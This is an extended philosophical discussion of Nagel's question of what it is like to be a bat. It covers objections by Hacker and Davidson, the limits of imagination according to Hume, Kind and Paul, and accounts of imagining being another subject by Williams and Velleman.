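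Stoljar (2016), in *The Semantics of ‘What it’s like’ and the Nature of Consciousness*, proposes that "what it is like" sentences are about how an event affects someone. Suppose Mary gets anxious whenever Bill goes bungee jumping. To ask what it is like for Mary when Bill jumps is to ask how his jumping affects her. On this account, to ask what it is like for a bat to be a bat is to ask how being a bat affects it. The word "bat" appears twice because the animal has two roles. Such repetition is not a problem in general, since an army psychiatrist would understand the question "What does it do to a soldier to be a soldier?"

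Hacker could reply that the soldier might have stayed a civilian, whereas the bat had no alternative. But questions about effects can make sense even without an alternative. A biologist can ask how being a mammal affects a bat, and answer that the bat needs a lot of food to keep warm and feed its young on milk. Nothing could be a bat without being a mammal, but the biologist can compare bats with other animals, such as lizards, which need much less food.

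We can also avoid the problem by asking about something bats do. "What is it like for a bat to find a moth by sonar?" has both contrasts Hacker requires. We can contrast bats with dolphins, which also use sonar, and finding a moth by sonar with finding it by sight. This question is also closer to Nagel's real concern, the specific character of sonar experience.

None of this shows that the phrase "what it is like" picks out consciousness. Paul Snowdon pointed out in 2010 that people also use it when no experience is involved. D'Ambrosio and Stoljar illustrate this with the question of what it will be like for the United Kingdom to leave the European Union. Stoljar's account allows for such cases, since an event can affect a country, but Gaskin argues that the account fails. The semantics is therefore unsettled, though Hellie, Stoljar and Gaskin all find the phrase meaningful. Hacker needs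 more than the phrase's peculiar grammar to make his case.

### Attitudes and appearances

Some of Nagel's defenders say that ordinary grammar is irrelevant. Greg Janzen replied to Hacker and Snowdon in 2011 that philosophers use "what it is like" as a technical term, so objections to the everyday phrase don't apply. Jonathan Farrell (not the B. A. Farrell of 1950) rejects this defence in *‘What it is Like’ Talk is not Technical Talk* (2016), which shows that people outside philosophy used the phrase to talk about experience long before Nagel did. A writer in 1891 mentioned someone who did not know what it is like to be scorched by lightning. In a 1912 translation of Chekhov's *The Sea-gull*, Nina asks a well-known writer, "What is it like to be famous?", and what sensations it gives him.

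Owesen (2023) has since defended the technical view. If he is right, Hacker can fairly ask philosophers to define their term. If Farrell is right, philosophers' use of the phrase has to fit ordinary usage, but so does Hacker's claim that people who ask what an experience is like want to know about someone's attitude to it.

One of Farrell's examples is hard to reconcile with that claim. In 1938 a newspaper in Bath described a blind man who had been able to see at birth. His great regret was that he had lost his sight too early to remember what it is like to see. He probably wished he could remember how things look, and surely not whether he had enjoyed seeing.

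Hacker could agree, and say that how things look is a matter of their colours and shapes, which are qualities of the things and not of seeing them. But then we can put Nagel's question in those terms and ask how a moth seems to a bat that finds it by sonar. A zoologist can list what the bat detects, such as the moth's distance, size and movement. She could also give the blind man a list of everything sighted people can detect by eye. He might learn a lot from it, but it wouldn't give him what he was missing. So it is not true that any well-informed person can already answer Nagel's question.

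Dupré's talking bat leaves the same question open. If the bat told us that it loved swooping on mosquitoes, we would understand, but we could still wonder how a mosquito seems to the bat just before it swoops. Dupré might reply that if the bat could tell us this too, it would only be giving us more objective description. That reply assumes that every listener can understand what one listener can. A man who says that a cake tastes of coffee tells other coffee drinkers much more about the taste than he tells someone who has never tasted anything. This fits Nagel's view that understanding depends on similarity.

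Another of Hacker's objections comes from Wittgenstein. When philosophers try to say what seeing red is like, they often fall back on "like *this*". If they hold up a red sample, "this" refers to its colour. Hacker thinks that if they try to point inwardly at the experience, they might as well say "This is this." He quotes Wittgenstein's comparison with a passenger in a hurry who pushes against the inside of the car to make it go faster. He also notes that Nagel never says what even one experience is like.

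He is right that pointing inwardly doesn't describe anything. But a question may have a meaning even if we can't put the answer into words, and one sign of this is that people can be wrong about the answer. A woman deaf from birth might suppose that hearing a trumpet is rather like feeling a buzz on the skin. If surgeons then gave her hearing and she found that it was nothing like that, her guess would have been wrong, so it must have been about something. It wasn't about her attitude to the sound, since she might have rightly expected to enjoy it.

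Several of Hacker's points still hold if we drop the phrase and ask how the moth seems to the bat. He is right that the texture of a moth's wing is not a texture of the bat's experience. It is also misleading to talk as if there were one thing it is like to be a bat, since a bat may be hunting at one moment and half asleep in an attic the next. Dupré makes a similar remark about being himself. The phrase also does little to explain consciousness. On the thinnest reading Hellie considers, to say that there is something an experience is like for its subject is to say that the experience is "some way as regards its subject". He accepts that, on this reading, we can learn very little about the nature of consciousness from the phrase's grammar.

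The deaf woman could find out that her guess was wrong because she gained hearing, but no zoologist will ever gain a bat's sonar. If no human could conceive of the answer to Nagel's question, one may doubt that there is any fact for humans to be wrong about.

### Nagel's realism

Nagel accepts that there may be "facts beyond the reach of human concepts". His first example is transfinite numbers, the infinite numbers of different sizes that Georg Cantor discovered in the nineteenth century. Nagel says they would have existed even if the Black Death had killed everyone long before Cantor. Humans were able to form that concept, though, and might only have run out of time. Nagel suggests that there may also be facts humans could never conceive, however long the species lasted, because our minds can't work with the concepts required. Other beings might be able to notice this limit in us, but he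 doubts that the suggestion depends on such beings existing or even being possible.

Nagel imagines Martians who might credit us with perception and appetite but wrongly deny that our experience has any more specific character. He thinks we would make the same mistake if we treated talk of detailed bat experience as meaningless because we couldn't describe the details. He calls this sort of denial "the crudest form of cognitive dissonance".

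This example will not persuade Hacker as it stands, because he denies that we know what it is like to be us. But Nagel can make his point without the phrase "what it is like to be us". Suppose the Martians have no sight and conclude that red things do not look any particular way to human beings. Hacker himself says that people with normal sight know perfectly well that seeing red differs from seeing blue. The Martians would therefore be wrong, and we can check this by looking at something red and something blue.

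### Davidson's objection

Davidson published "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" in 1974, the year of Nagel's bat paper, though he was not writing about animals. He argued that we can't make sense of the popular idea that different peoples, or scientists in different periods, may organise the world by concepts so different that neither side could translate what the other says.

Suppose someone claims that a group of strangers has a language we could never translate, even in part. Davidson asks what reason we could have to think their noises are a language at all. Someone might answer that the strangers have a set of concepts that fits the facts as well as ours does. Davidson argues that this only means that what they assert is largely true. So we need to understand what it would be for sentences to be true in a language we can't translate.

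Davidson thought that we do not understand this. He relied on the logician Alfred Tarski, who showed how to define truth for a language. If we define truth for German in English, the definition must imply that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. It must imply a similar statement for every German sentence, pairing it with an English translation. Davidson believed that this requirement captures our best intuition about how we use the concept of truth. He concluded that without translation we do not understand the idea that sentences in the strangers' language are true.

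Davidson also considered languages we could translate only in part. To interpret strangers at all, we have to assume they agree with us about a great many things. If some of their remarks still make no sense to us, we may differ in our concepts or only in our opinions, and he thought nothing could settle in general which it was.

We can turn this into an objection to Nagel. If we understand truth only through sentences that we could translate into our own language, it is hard to see what Nagel could mean by a fact that no human language could express.

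### People with a mental age of nine

Nagel replied in chapter 6 of *The View from Nowhere*. He took Davidson's argument to lead to a form of idealism, the view that what exists can't extend beyond what we could think about. In response, he described people who never pass a mental age of nine. They can talk and they know many things, but they will never understand Einstein's general theory of relativity or Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal proof. The rest of us can see that there are truths they can't grasp.

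Nagel next supposes that everyone is like this, so nobody understands relativity. The theory would still be true. A philosopher among them might wonder whether there were things about the world that they could never understand, and there would be. A companion might object that the idea makes no sense, since none of them could say what these things were. If that objection were sound, it would prove that they were not missing anything, when in fact they would be missing relativity.

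Nagel thinks we may be in the same position as the people with a mental age of nine. There could be beings who can conceive of things we can't, just as we can conceive of things those people can't, and these beings could truly say that there are things beyond our understanding. If we imagine the same world without those beings, the things we can't conceive would still exist. We can think this because we have general concepts, such as "everything that exists", which don't require us to list what they cover.

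Davidson could point out that these people's language translates easily into ours, so Nagel hasn't described an untranslatable language. But our language is untranslatable for them, because they can't translate our physics into anything they understand, and our physics is still true. Davidson could reply that a truth only has to be one that somebody could translate. He would then have given up the idea that *our* concepts set the limit, which is all Nagel needs him to concede.

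Nagel's reply therefore works against the inference from "we could never conceive it" to "there is no such fact". It carries over to experience quite well in one respect. The philosopher with a mental age of nine has no idea what sort of thing he is missing, but we can say which bat and which moth we mean, and when the echo came back. "There is some way that the moth seems to this bat" is an ordinary English sentence that we can translate into German. We just lack a way to fill in the details. The bat has no language for us to translate, and our reasons for thinking that it has experiences never depended on language.

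The comparison is weaker in another respect. People with a mental age of nine lack a theory that someone else could write down, and nobody doubts that the theory states facts. But if Lewis is right that knowing what an experience is like is a set of abilities, then what we lack in the case of sonar is an ability, like the ability to whistle, rather than knowledge of a fact. Nagel's answer to Davidson shows that there can be facts beyond our concepts, but he needs a separate argument that what sonar is like for a bat is one of them.

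Even if the question is meaningful, human beings may still be able to conceive what it is like to be a bat. In 1974 Nagel wrote only that such understanding "may be permanently denied to us". The people in Nagel's example who have a mental age of nine can't understand relativity because he has stipulated a limit to what they can learn. Nobody has stipulated such a limit on how well human beings can understand sonar, so we would have to find out how far people can get beyond the experiences they have had.

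## Imagining an experience one has never had

Most of what people imagine is only partly new. Anyone who has seen cats and purple curtains can picture a purple cat. Nagel thinks imagination always works on material from past experience, and that this is why it fails with the bat. He says he can't imagine the bat's experience by adding to his own, taking parts away or modifying it. Supposing that he was slowly turning into a bat wouldn't help either, because nothing in his present make-up would let him imagine what the later stages would be like for him. Only the experiences of real bats could give him much of a clue, and those are what he is trying to imagine.

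Nagel's eleventh note, on how we imagine brain states and pains, suggests why past experience matters so much. A person can picture a bat using only what he calls perceptual imagination, but imagining the bat's experience takes sympathetic imagination. She can do that only if her mind can use what she has already felt and perceived to produce a state resembling the experience.

### Extending and combining

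The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume described a man who has seen every shade of blue except one. If someone lays out the other shades from darkest to lightest, the man will notice a gap, and Hume thought the man could fill it from his imagination. This conflicted with Hume's view that all our simple ideas copy earlier impressions, and he treated it as a rare exception. Philosophers call what the man does extrapolation. He uses experiences that vary along some dimension, here from dark to light, to imagine one he has never had.

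Recombination joins elements that were experienced separately. A woman who has seen red things and heard trumpets, but never both at once, can still imagine seeing red while hearing a trumpet. People often use the two methods together. Someone who has never eaten grapefruit may get fairly close to its taste by remembering the taste of an orange and imagining it more sour and bitter.

Extrapolation and recombination both depend on phenomenal concepts that a person already has. She forms her first ones by attending to her own experiences, and more general ones by noticing what several experiences have in common. She can then extrapolate further along a dimension she knows, or recombine elements she knows. But if an experience has a dimension or an element that none of hers has, she has nothing to extend or combine, so even perfect skill at both methods would not let her imagine it.

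Three numbers can describe a colour: its lightness, its position between green and red, and its position between blue and yellow. A neutral grey has the form (*x*, 0, 0). Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room, can imagine any grey between a dark one at (20, 0, 0) and a light one at (80, 0, 0). However she mixes greys, the second and third numbers stay at zero, so she never arrives at a red such as (50, 70, 50). She can write those numbers down and work out that red lies off the line of greys she knows, but this gives her no idea of how red looks.

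If bat sonar has an element or a dimension that human experience lacks, this explains why we fail to imagine it. Nagel's evidence for that condition is weaker than it may seem. He says there is no reason to suppose that sonar is subjectively like anything we can experience, but that is not a reason to suppose that it is unlike everything we can experience. Bats use their ears to detect the echoes, so sonar may be something like human hearing.

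McGinn, in *Do Bats Know What it is Like to be Human?*, points out that the difficulty may run in only one direction. Bats have all five of our senses, though some are less acute, while we lack one of theirs. He concludes that bats, and even mice, know what human sensations are like, though neither knows what it is like to do mathematics or philosophy. This conclusion is hasty, since a mouse may have the ingredients of human sensation without forming an idea of anyone else's experience. But he is right that one creature can lack an ingredient another has without the reverse being true.

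Imagining life without a sense one has can also be hard. Nagel said that he couldn't access the experience of a person deaf and blind from birth. A blindfold gives a sighted man some idea of losing his sight, but that is different from never having had it. He sees darkness and knows what he is missing, whereas someone blind from birth may never have experienced darkness and may use touch in ways he has never needed to.

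### How big a gulf?

Nagel's reasoning has spread well beyond bats. People often say that nobody can know what it is like to lose a child, or to be black in America, without having lived through it. The philosopher Amy Kind (2021), in *Bridging the Divide*, finds the same line of thought behind many such remarks and calls it the "Too Big a Gulf" argument. It concerns what she calls experiential perspectives, which are broad types that many people can share, much like Nagel's points of view. In outline it runs:

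1. A person cannot directly experience a perspective other than her own.
2. So she can reach another perspective only by imagining it.
3. To imagine it, she has to work on material from her own past.
4. Where the other perspective is vastly different from hers, her past does not supply enough material.
5. So she cannot imagine a vastly different perspective.
6. So vastly different perspectives are closed to her.

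"Closed" here means closed in principle, however hard someone tries. Kind stresses that the argument covers only *vastly* different perspectives. Nagel allows that people can often adopt points of view other than their own, but Kind finds that her students forget this and conclude from the bat example that nobody can imagine being anyone else.

Kind accepts premise 3 and calls the process it describes imaginative scaffolding. We start from experiences we have had and build towards ones we have not. In an earlier paper, she gives the example of a walk to a desert oasis. Someone who has hiked other desert trails and seen pictures of an oasis can work out quite well what this walk would be like. Scaffolding uses the same additions, subtractions and modifications that Nagel describes, but Kind thinks they can take people much further than he allows.

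Kind therefore attacks premise 4, which she says its supporters seldom defend. When they do, they usually argue that our bodies and social circumstances limit what we can imagine. Catriona Mackenzie and Jackie Leach Scully argue this about non-disabled people imagining being disabled. Kind notices, however, that they call one such task "extremely difficult", which falls short of calling it impossible. She finds the same gap in the philosopher George Yancy's remarks on race. Yancy says that being white in America is enough to make someone fail to understand what it is like to be black. But he also says that black people have had to learn what goes on in the white world, so at least some people do come to understand the experience of another race. He partly blames white supremacy for white people's failure to do so, and white supremacy could change.

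Kind also appeals to books. The philosopher Susan Brison credits Patricia Williams's *The Alchemy of Race and Rights* with giving readers imaginative access to what it is like to be a victim of racial discrimination. Barack Obama has said that reading novels made him better able, as president, to imagine what was going on in people's lives. If such readers are right, their own past experiences gave them enough material to imagine experiences they had never had. Kind adds that they may gain understanding, which comes in degrees, rather than knowledge, which philosophers usually treat as all or nothing.

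When a reader feels that a novel has helped her understand another person's experience, that feeling is weak evidence that she does understand it, because she would probably feel the same if she had misunderstood it. This doesn't undermine Kind's argument, since she wants only to show that nobody has proved it impossible to imagine such an experience. She acknowledges that she has not shown that anyone succeeds, or how the scaffolding would work in detail. She concludes that premise 4 is false if "vastly different" covers differences of race, gender or trauma, and that some narrower version of it may be true.

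I think the argument goes wrong with the word "gulf", which suggests that what matters is how much two lives differ overall. A nun and a soldier lead very different lives, but both have been cold, afraid, bored and proud. Twin sisters may lead almost the same life, yet if one was born with no sense of smell, she can't imagine the smell of coffee. The narrower premise should therefore be that a person's past does not supply enough material for imagining another's experience when that experience has an element or a dimension that hers has never had. None of Kind's examples counts against this premise, because readers of a memoir about racism already know fear and humiliation. Even so, the premise would prevent us from imagining only part of a bat's perspective, since bats also get hungry, as we do.

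Step 2 is also open to doubt. Nagel himself hoped for a way to describe experience without relying on imagination. If that is possible, step 6 does not follow from step 5.

### Expecting a first child

L. A. Paul (2015), in *What You Can’t Expect When You’re Expecting*, argues that some human experiences are also unimaginable to people who haven't had them. She calls an experience "epistemically transformative" if it teaches someone what something is like and she could not have found this out without it. An experience is "personally transformative" if it radically changes what it is like to be her, perhaps by changing what she cares about most. Mary's first sight of red is epistemically transformative. Before she leaves the room, she can't work out what seeing red is like from having seen greys. So she can't tell whether red will delight or frighten her, and even if somebody told her that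 it would frighten her, she would not know how intense her fear while seeing red would be.

Paul thinks someone deciding whether to have a first child is in Mary's position. Couples are supposed to think about what being parents would be like for them and decide on that basis. On the standard theory of rational choice, they should multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total.

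Suppose a woman gives her life without children a value of 0, and thinks she has a 70 per cent chance of being happy as a mother and a 30 per cent chance of being miserable. If the happiness is worth 100 to her and the misery −50, the expected value of having a child is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 50 = 55, and she should have one. If the happiness is worth only 20 and the misery −100, the expected value is 14 − 30 = −16, and she should not. She can't work out which pair of values is right from words such as "happy" and "miserable". Paul argues that she could learn this only from experience, so she can't rationally choose either way on this basis.

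Paul argues that a woman who has never had a child can't learn what it is like by asking other parents, and uses Lewis's example of Vegemite to explain why. Being told that Vegemite tastes rather like Marmite helps only someone who has tasted Marmite. Looking after a nephew teaches a woman how to hold a baby and change a nappy, but in Paul's view it doesn't teach her what it is like to carry, give birth to and raise her own child, partly because babysitting doesn't bring the same hormonal changes. She may guess correctly what it will be like, but Paul doesn't count a lucky guess as knowledge.

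Paul usually treats imagining an experience and knowing how much one would like it together, but one example in the paper separates them. She supposes that a perfect duplicate of the woman has a child and reports back. The duplicate could tell the woman what values to use in her calculation, and the woman could then choose rationally. Paul still thinks the duplicate probably couldn't tell her what having a child is like. If so, a person can know how much she would like an experience without being able to imagine it, and Paul's claim about imagination does not depend on her claim about rational choice.

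Kind (2018), in *What Imagination Teaches*, replies that it is hard to say which experiences are new in the required sense. Paul counts a first taste of durian, a pungent fruit, as new, but not the taste of one more strawberry. Kind considers climbing Everest. Climbers report that it changed their lives in ways they could not have understood beforehand. Yet someone who has climbed Kilimanjaro and used ice axes and oxygen masks has already had every kind of experience that Everest involves, unless "climbing Everest" is itself a kind. If kinds are that narrow, tasting another strawberry is also a new kind of experience.

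Kind then suggests that people could approach parental love from the loves they already know, for parents, friends, partners and dogs. Being a parent is a long and complicated experience, so they could imagine it in parts. She suspects that most people give up after a few minutes, as she did. When she has presented the paper, a few audience members have said they tried seriously before having children and got it pretty much right.

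However, these parents were judging their earlier imaginings from memory, which parenthood may have reshaped. A study that questions people beforehand would be more useful. According to the Templeton Foundation, Paul and a collaborator, Xie, designed one that surveys expectant parents before and after the birth. The researchers want to find out whether new parents feel they have learned something profound that they couldn't have learned in another way. People could have that feeling and be mistaken, so it would help to compare their detailed predictions with their later reports.

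*Mother Knows Best*, which extends Paul's idea to pregnancy, includes the milder and more plausible claim that "significant barriers" make it difficult to convey what pregnancy is like to people who have never been pregnant. A childless woman who knows love, worry and exhaustion seems to have more relevant experience to draw on than Mary has with red. She is more like the person who knows oranges but has never eaten a grapefruit. She may be badly wrong about the intensity, and the experience may include some feeling she has never had, but she would still have some idea of what it is like.

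### What practice can add

Kind's main complaint about Nagel and Paul is that they judge what people can imagine by what most of us can imagine. She argues that imagining is a skill, and in *Learning to Imagine* (Kind, 2022) she discusses how people might train it. She once watched a street performer fold himself into a small glass box, which she would have thought impossible. Some people's feats of imagination are just as surprising. The inventor Nikola Tesla said that he designed and ran machines in his head, and could give his workmen the measurements of every part without making a drawing. Satoshi Kamiya, an origami artist, folded a paper dragon with a thousand scales. He first pictured it finished, then unfolded it in his mind one piece at a time.

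In an essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, Kind applies this to the bat. Her example is the animal scientist Temple Grandin, who designs equipment for handling cattle by imagining how it will look and feel to a cow. The cattle react to the finished equipment as Grandin expects. Kind thinks that someone who knew bats as well as Grandin knows cows might be able to imagine a bat's point of view, though she admits that going from cows to bats is a considerable step.

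These people seem to be doing extrapolation and recombination unusually well. The performer in the glass box bends the limbs he has, and training could not give him new ones. Grandin shares sight, hearing and fear with the cows. Kind also mentions virtual reality games and training in human echolocation, but these give people new experiences to build on instead of making them better at using old ones.

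Practice also usually depends on finding out how one did. Kind's son learned a difficult table-tennis serve over hundreds of attempts, and each time he could see where the ball went. People who imagine a sofa in their living room can check when it arrives. Kind thinks it is too demanding to ask how we could know that we had imagined the bat's experience correctly, since we don't worry about this with sofas. This is a fair answer to Nagel, who asked whether we can conceive of the bat's experience, not whether we can check. But being unable to check is a problem for Kind's comparison with other skills. Someone who imagines being a bat can find out whether she has predicted its behaviour, but not whether her imagined sonar is getting closer to the bat's experience, so it is hard to see how she would improve.

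Kind concedes that Mary may be a real exception, and so may someone trying to imagine a new sense, such as one for magnetic fields. She mentions one way Mary might still imagine red, proposed by the philosopher Paul Churchland. Untrained listeners often hear a chord as a single sound with no parts, but a trained musician can read the notes of an unfamiliar chord and imagine how it sounds. Churchland suggests that the experience of red may also have parts, which nobody has noticed yet, and that Mary might then be able to assemble it from them.

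The musician, though, has heard the separate notes before. If red has hidden parts, Mary also needs to have met those parts in her greys or in some other experience. The same condition applies to imagining a bat's sonar. Neither Nagel nor Kind can tell us whether the experience of sonar is made up only of elements we know from hearing, touch and sight, or includes one that no human being has experienced.

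### Elizabeth Costello's reply

In 1997 the novelist J. M. Coetzee gave two Tanner Lectures on Human Values as a story, *The Lives of Animals*. Its main character, Elizabeth Costello, is an ageing novelist visiting an American college to speak about animals. She finds Nagel's answer "tragically limited" and says that "there are no bounds to the sympathetic imagination." She uses "sympathetic" differently from Nagel, who used it for a way of imagining any mental state. She means a capacity of the heart to share another's being, which some people lack and others choose not to use.

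She begins by saying that, for moments at a time, she knows what it is like to be a corpse. If human beings can think their way into their own deaths, she argues, they should be able to think their way into the life of a bat. But there is nothing it is like to be a corpse, as she half admits when she says that in those moments she knows something a corpse cannot know. She has grasped, with terror, that her experience will end. That is a remarkable thought, but it doesn't require her to imagine an experience unlike her own.

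Costello's proof, as she calls it, is that she once wrote a novel about Marion Bloom, a James Joyce character. If she could think her way into someone who never existed, she argues, she can think her way into a bat, a chimpanzee or an oyster, since she shares "the substrate of life" with them. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews presents this as her refutation of Nagel, but her argument doesn't address his difficulty. Bats are hard to imagine because their senses differ from ours, and this has nothing to do with whether they exist. Marion Bloom has human senses and feelings, so Costello could draw on her own experience to imagine her. The oyster raises a further problem. Nagel avoided animals that people might doubt have any experience. If an oyster has none, a novelist who thinks her way into it has imagined something that isn't there, and she can't discover the mistake through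 sympathy.

Costello makes a better point when she says that a living bat, like a living human, is "full of being", that one name for this is joy, and that the differences in their senses are secondary. Nagel can accept much of this, since he already credits bats with general feelings such as fear and hunger. This point may even be what matters most for Costello's purpose, which is to get her audience to think about slaughterhouses. She says the horror of the Nazi death camps was that the killers refused to think themselves into the place of their victims, and that refusal had nothing to do with lacking the sensory experience needed to imagine it. Still, a person could be sure that a hunting bat was full of joy and have no idea how the moth seemed to it.

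Coetzee keeps some distance from Elizabeth Costello's view. Her son thinks her talk "ill argued". In *The Limits of Sympathy*, Baker compares her claim with the statement in Coetzee's novel *Disgrace* that "there is a limit to sympathy".

### Rough conceptions and schematic ones

Nagel says that our conception of bat experience is "schematic", but he also allows that a conception may be "rough or partial", which is a different limitation. Someone who knows the taste of oranges and tries to imagine grapefruit has a rough conception, because what he imagines resembles the taste, though not very closely. Someone who has never tasted anything and learns that grapefruit has a strong flavour has a schematic conception. He is right about the general type of experience but has nothing in mind that resembles the taste. It is also possible to lack even a schematic conception. Nagel expects that if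 there is conscious life elsewhere in the universe, we could not describe some of it even in our most general terms for experience.

Learning more does not always turn a schematic conception into a rough one. The second man could study grapefruit for years, learn how strong its flavour is compared with a hundred others, and still have nothing in mind that resembled it. Similarly, a zoologist can keep learning about the distances and textures that bats detect, but to form a rough conception of sonar she also needs some experience that is a little like it. This is why Nagel's remark about blind people who use echoes matters so much to his concession.

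A person can therefore understand some of a bat's experiences better than others. She may have a rough conception of its hunger and fear, and perhaps of how it hears another bat squeak, but only a schematic conception of its sonar. McGinn, answering a reader, says that knowing what it is like comes in degrees. He thinks that people and cats each know the basic facts about how the other's senses feel, but don't know them fully. He thinks the bat, as philosophers usually describe it, is a different case.

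All of this concerns the material we have for imagining. Nagel also complained that he could imagine only what a bat's life would be like for *him*, and that problem would remain even if the material were complete. Someone who could imagine sonar in every detail might still have imagined only what it would be like for her.

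## Imagining being another subject

Suppose a zoologist could produce in her imagination an experience exactly like the one a bat has when an echo returns from a moth. Nagel objected that when he imagined having webbed arms, he imagined only what they would be like for *him*. The same objection seems to apply to the zoologist, since she is the one imagining the sonar.

However, the words "for him" are ambiguous. They could mean that Nagel has imagined his own experience and not the bat's, or that he has imagined the experience of a creature with a human brain. Nagel's next remark supports the second reading. He says that if he could look and behave like a bat "without changing my fundamental structure", his experiences would not be anything like a bat's. The obvious remedy is to imagine changing that structure as well.

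Nagel is wary of this remedy because he finds it "doubtful that any meaning can be attached" to the supposition that he has the internal constitution of a bat. He does not explain this doubt, but it is easy to share. Anything with a bat's brain and nerves would be a bat, and it is hard to say what would make that bat Nagel. Hacker, who objected to the words "for a bat to be a bat", went further, holding that only a bat could have been a bat.

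### Turning into a bat

Nagel says he couldn't imagine the later stages of a gradual change into a bat, although such a change might seem to avoid the problem because each stage differs only slightly from the one before. He says nothing more about the case, but we can also ask what someone would learn by undergoing the change.

Suppose the zoologist volunteers. In the first month she grows the ears and brain tissue for sonar but keeps her memory and language. Over the following months she loses her speech, then her memories, and finally any thought of herself as someone who once studied bats, and by the end of the year there is a bat in the laboratory.

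Suppose a researcher who wonders what it is like to be a bat is turned into one. The bat has the experiences she was curious about, but so does every other bat. It doesn't remember wondering about them, and it can't compare sonar with human sight. Her colleagues can learn from it only what they could learn from any other bat. It is therefore hard to identify anyone who has learned what it is like to be a bat.

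The first month looks more promising, because the creature then uses sonar and still remembers what it wanted to know. It would learn what sonar is like in a largely human mind. But if the character of one experience depends on the rest of the mind, sonar may feel different to a bat, and the creature couldn't tell whether it did.

We might instead turn the bat back into a zoologist and hope that she remembers what sonar was like. If her restored human brain can produce a state that resembles the experience of sonar, she has the knowledge she wanted. In that case, human beings were able to imagine sonar all along and lacked only the experience, as Mary lacked the experience of red. If her brain can't produce such a state, she will know at most that something happened to her.

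Philosophers could disagree about whether the bat was ever really the zoologist. Some think that a person continues as long as her body does, and others that she continues as long as her memories and character do. The English philosopher Bernard Williams discussed stories in which two people seem to swap bodies. According to *Williams on the Self and the Future* (Ninan, 2021), he claimed that imagining such a case from the first-person point of view favours the body, while imagining it from the third-person point of view favours psychology. We can be drawn to both views in the zoologist's case too. If she hears that someone will hurt the bat next year, she may well dread the pain as her own, while a colleague may say that by then she will be gone. Nagel's question hardly depends on who is right, because even if the bat is the zoologist, she doesn't know now what its experience is like, and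 later she won't know that she has found out.

### Being Napoleon

Although it is hard to say what would make a bat Nagel, people find it natural to think that they might have been somebody else. Williams examines this thought in "Imagination and the Self", an essay in *Problems of the Self*. A man whose parents nearly emigrated when he was two can easily suppose that they did. He may go on to suppose that he had different parents, or lived in a different century. Williams notices that we can't take this nearly as far with other people, because if we change enough about someone else, we are soon just imagining some arbitrary person. But "I might have been ..." seems to make sense after almost any change, which suggests that the "I" has no particular body, past or character. Williams calls this "I" Cartesian, after Descartes.

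A problem arises when the man adds that he might never have existed, which most people would accept about themselves. He then has to say what the world would have lacked without him. He can't answer "a person with my history and appearance", because if he might have been somebody else, such a person might have existed without being him. He can only say that the world would have lacked one bare centre of consciousness. But nothing distinguishes one bare centre from another, so he can't say what would be missing.

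The same difficulty affects the man's thought that he might have been Napoleon, in a world where Napoleon was otherwise exactly as he was in ours. The man has only a centre of consciousness to contribute, and the real Napoleon already had one. Williams recalls Leibniz's reply to someone who wished to be King of China, which was that all this person wanted was to cease to exist and for there to be a king in China.

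This argument supports Nagel's doubt that it makes sense to suppose he had a bat's constitution. A bat that was Nagel but kept nothing of his would be exactly like a bat that was not Nagel. The zoologist's gradual change is a little different. Her body links her to the bat, so we can at least make sense of the claim that the bat was once a zoologist. But Leibniz's remark still applies to what she hoped to gain.

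Williams nevertheless thinks it is easy to imagine *being* Napoleon. He distinguishes simply visualising a scene from what he calls participation imagery, in which one acts and perceives within the scene. Someone who daydreams about being a racing driver may feel his hands tighten on the wheel and see wet tarmac through an oil-spattered windscreen. He may also see himself from outside, with a garland round his neck. To imagine being Napoleon, Williams would use participation imagery, looking out over the battlefield at Austerlitz, "vaguely aware of my short stature and my cockaded hat".

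If Williams put his imagining of being Napoleon into words, he might say "I have conquered", or wonder where poor Maria Walewska is now. He compares this to playing a part. When the actor Charles Boyer played Napoleon and said "I", the word stood for Napoleon, and a moment later Boyer could use it for himself again. The imagining involves only two people, the one who imagines and the one he imagines being, so we don't need a third thing, a Cartesian "I" that might have belonged to either of them. Williams concludes that he can imagine being Napoleon even though he can't understand what it would be for him to have been Napoleon. Boyer's performance likewise doesn't show that Boyer could have been Napoleon.

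So Nagel can try to imagine being a bat without anyone first explaining how he could have a bat's brain. But the comparison with acting has a drawback. Boyer could play Napoleon well without feeling anything Napoleon felt, and an actor who plays a bat behaves as a bat does, which is what Nagel complained of. Participation imagery has to supply experiences as well as behaviour, and Williams says he would draw on "whatever knowledge or illusions" he had about Napoleon. Williams has explained how we can imagine being someone else without confusion, but we may still get that person's experience badly wrong.

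### Who "I" refers to

The philosopher Zeno Vendler describes standing on a cliff above swimmers in a rough sea. A friend says "Just imagine swimming in that water", and he imagines the cold, the taste of salt and the tug of the current. If the friend had said "Just imagine *yourself* swimming in that water", he could instead have pictured his own scrawny body tossing about below. Vendler called the first kind of imagining subjective and the second objective. Picturing a bat from across the room is objective in his sense, and it would not help Nagel imagine being one.

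In *The Matter of Minds* (1984), Vendler argued that when he imagines being Ronald Reagan, he can't be imagining that Vendler and Reagan are the same man, because that is patently impossible and so can't be imagined. In *Self to Self*, Velleman (1996) quotes this argument along with a suggestion from Eric Lormand that casts doubt on it. Velleman could imagine that somebody froze Napoleon at birth and thawed him out in 1952, and that nurses handed him to an unsuspecting Mrs Velleman. In this story Velleman is Napoleon. But imagining it doesn't involve imagining how Austerlitz looked to Napoleon, who in this version was never there. So we may be able to imagine being identical with someone else, but this is not what we do when we try to see things through that person's eyes.

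Velleman argues that an imagined view can have two subjects. The actual subject is the person who has the image, and the notional subject is the person whose experience the image is supposed to copy. When Velleman imagines being Napoleon at Austerlitz, he is the actual subject and Napoleon is the notional one. If the imagining includes the words "I see smoke", the "I" refers to Napoleon.

He explains the thought "I am Napoleon" by comparing it with a map. A tourist at Austerlitz finds a map with the words "This map is here" and an arrow pointing to a small rectangle in one corner. The words show the tourist how to line up the map with what is in front of him, without describing any new feature of the battlefield. In the same way, "I am Napoleon" shows how to line up the imagined scene with the world, by indicating whose view it is. So if we report that Smith imagines that he is Napoleon,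 the word "he" marks the place of the "I" in a sentence that Smith could imagine Napoleon saying, and doesn't attribute anything to Smith.

Velleman's account can cover bats, even though they don't say "I". He remarks in a note that a cat stalking a mouse perceives the mouse as in front of *me* and close enough to pounce on, although the cat has no concept of a person. A bat closing in on a moth presumably perceives it similarly. The zoologist can therefore make a bat the notional subject of what she imagines.

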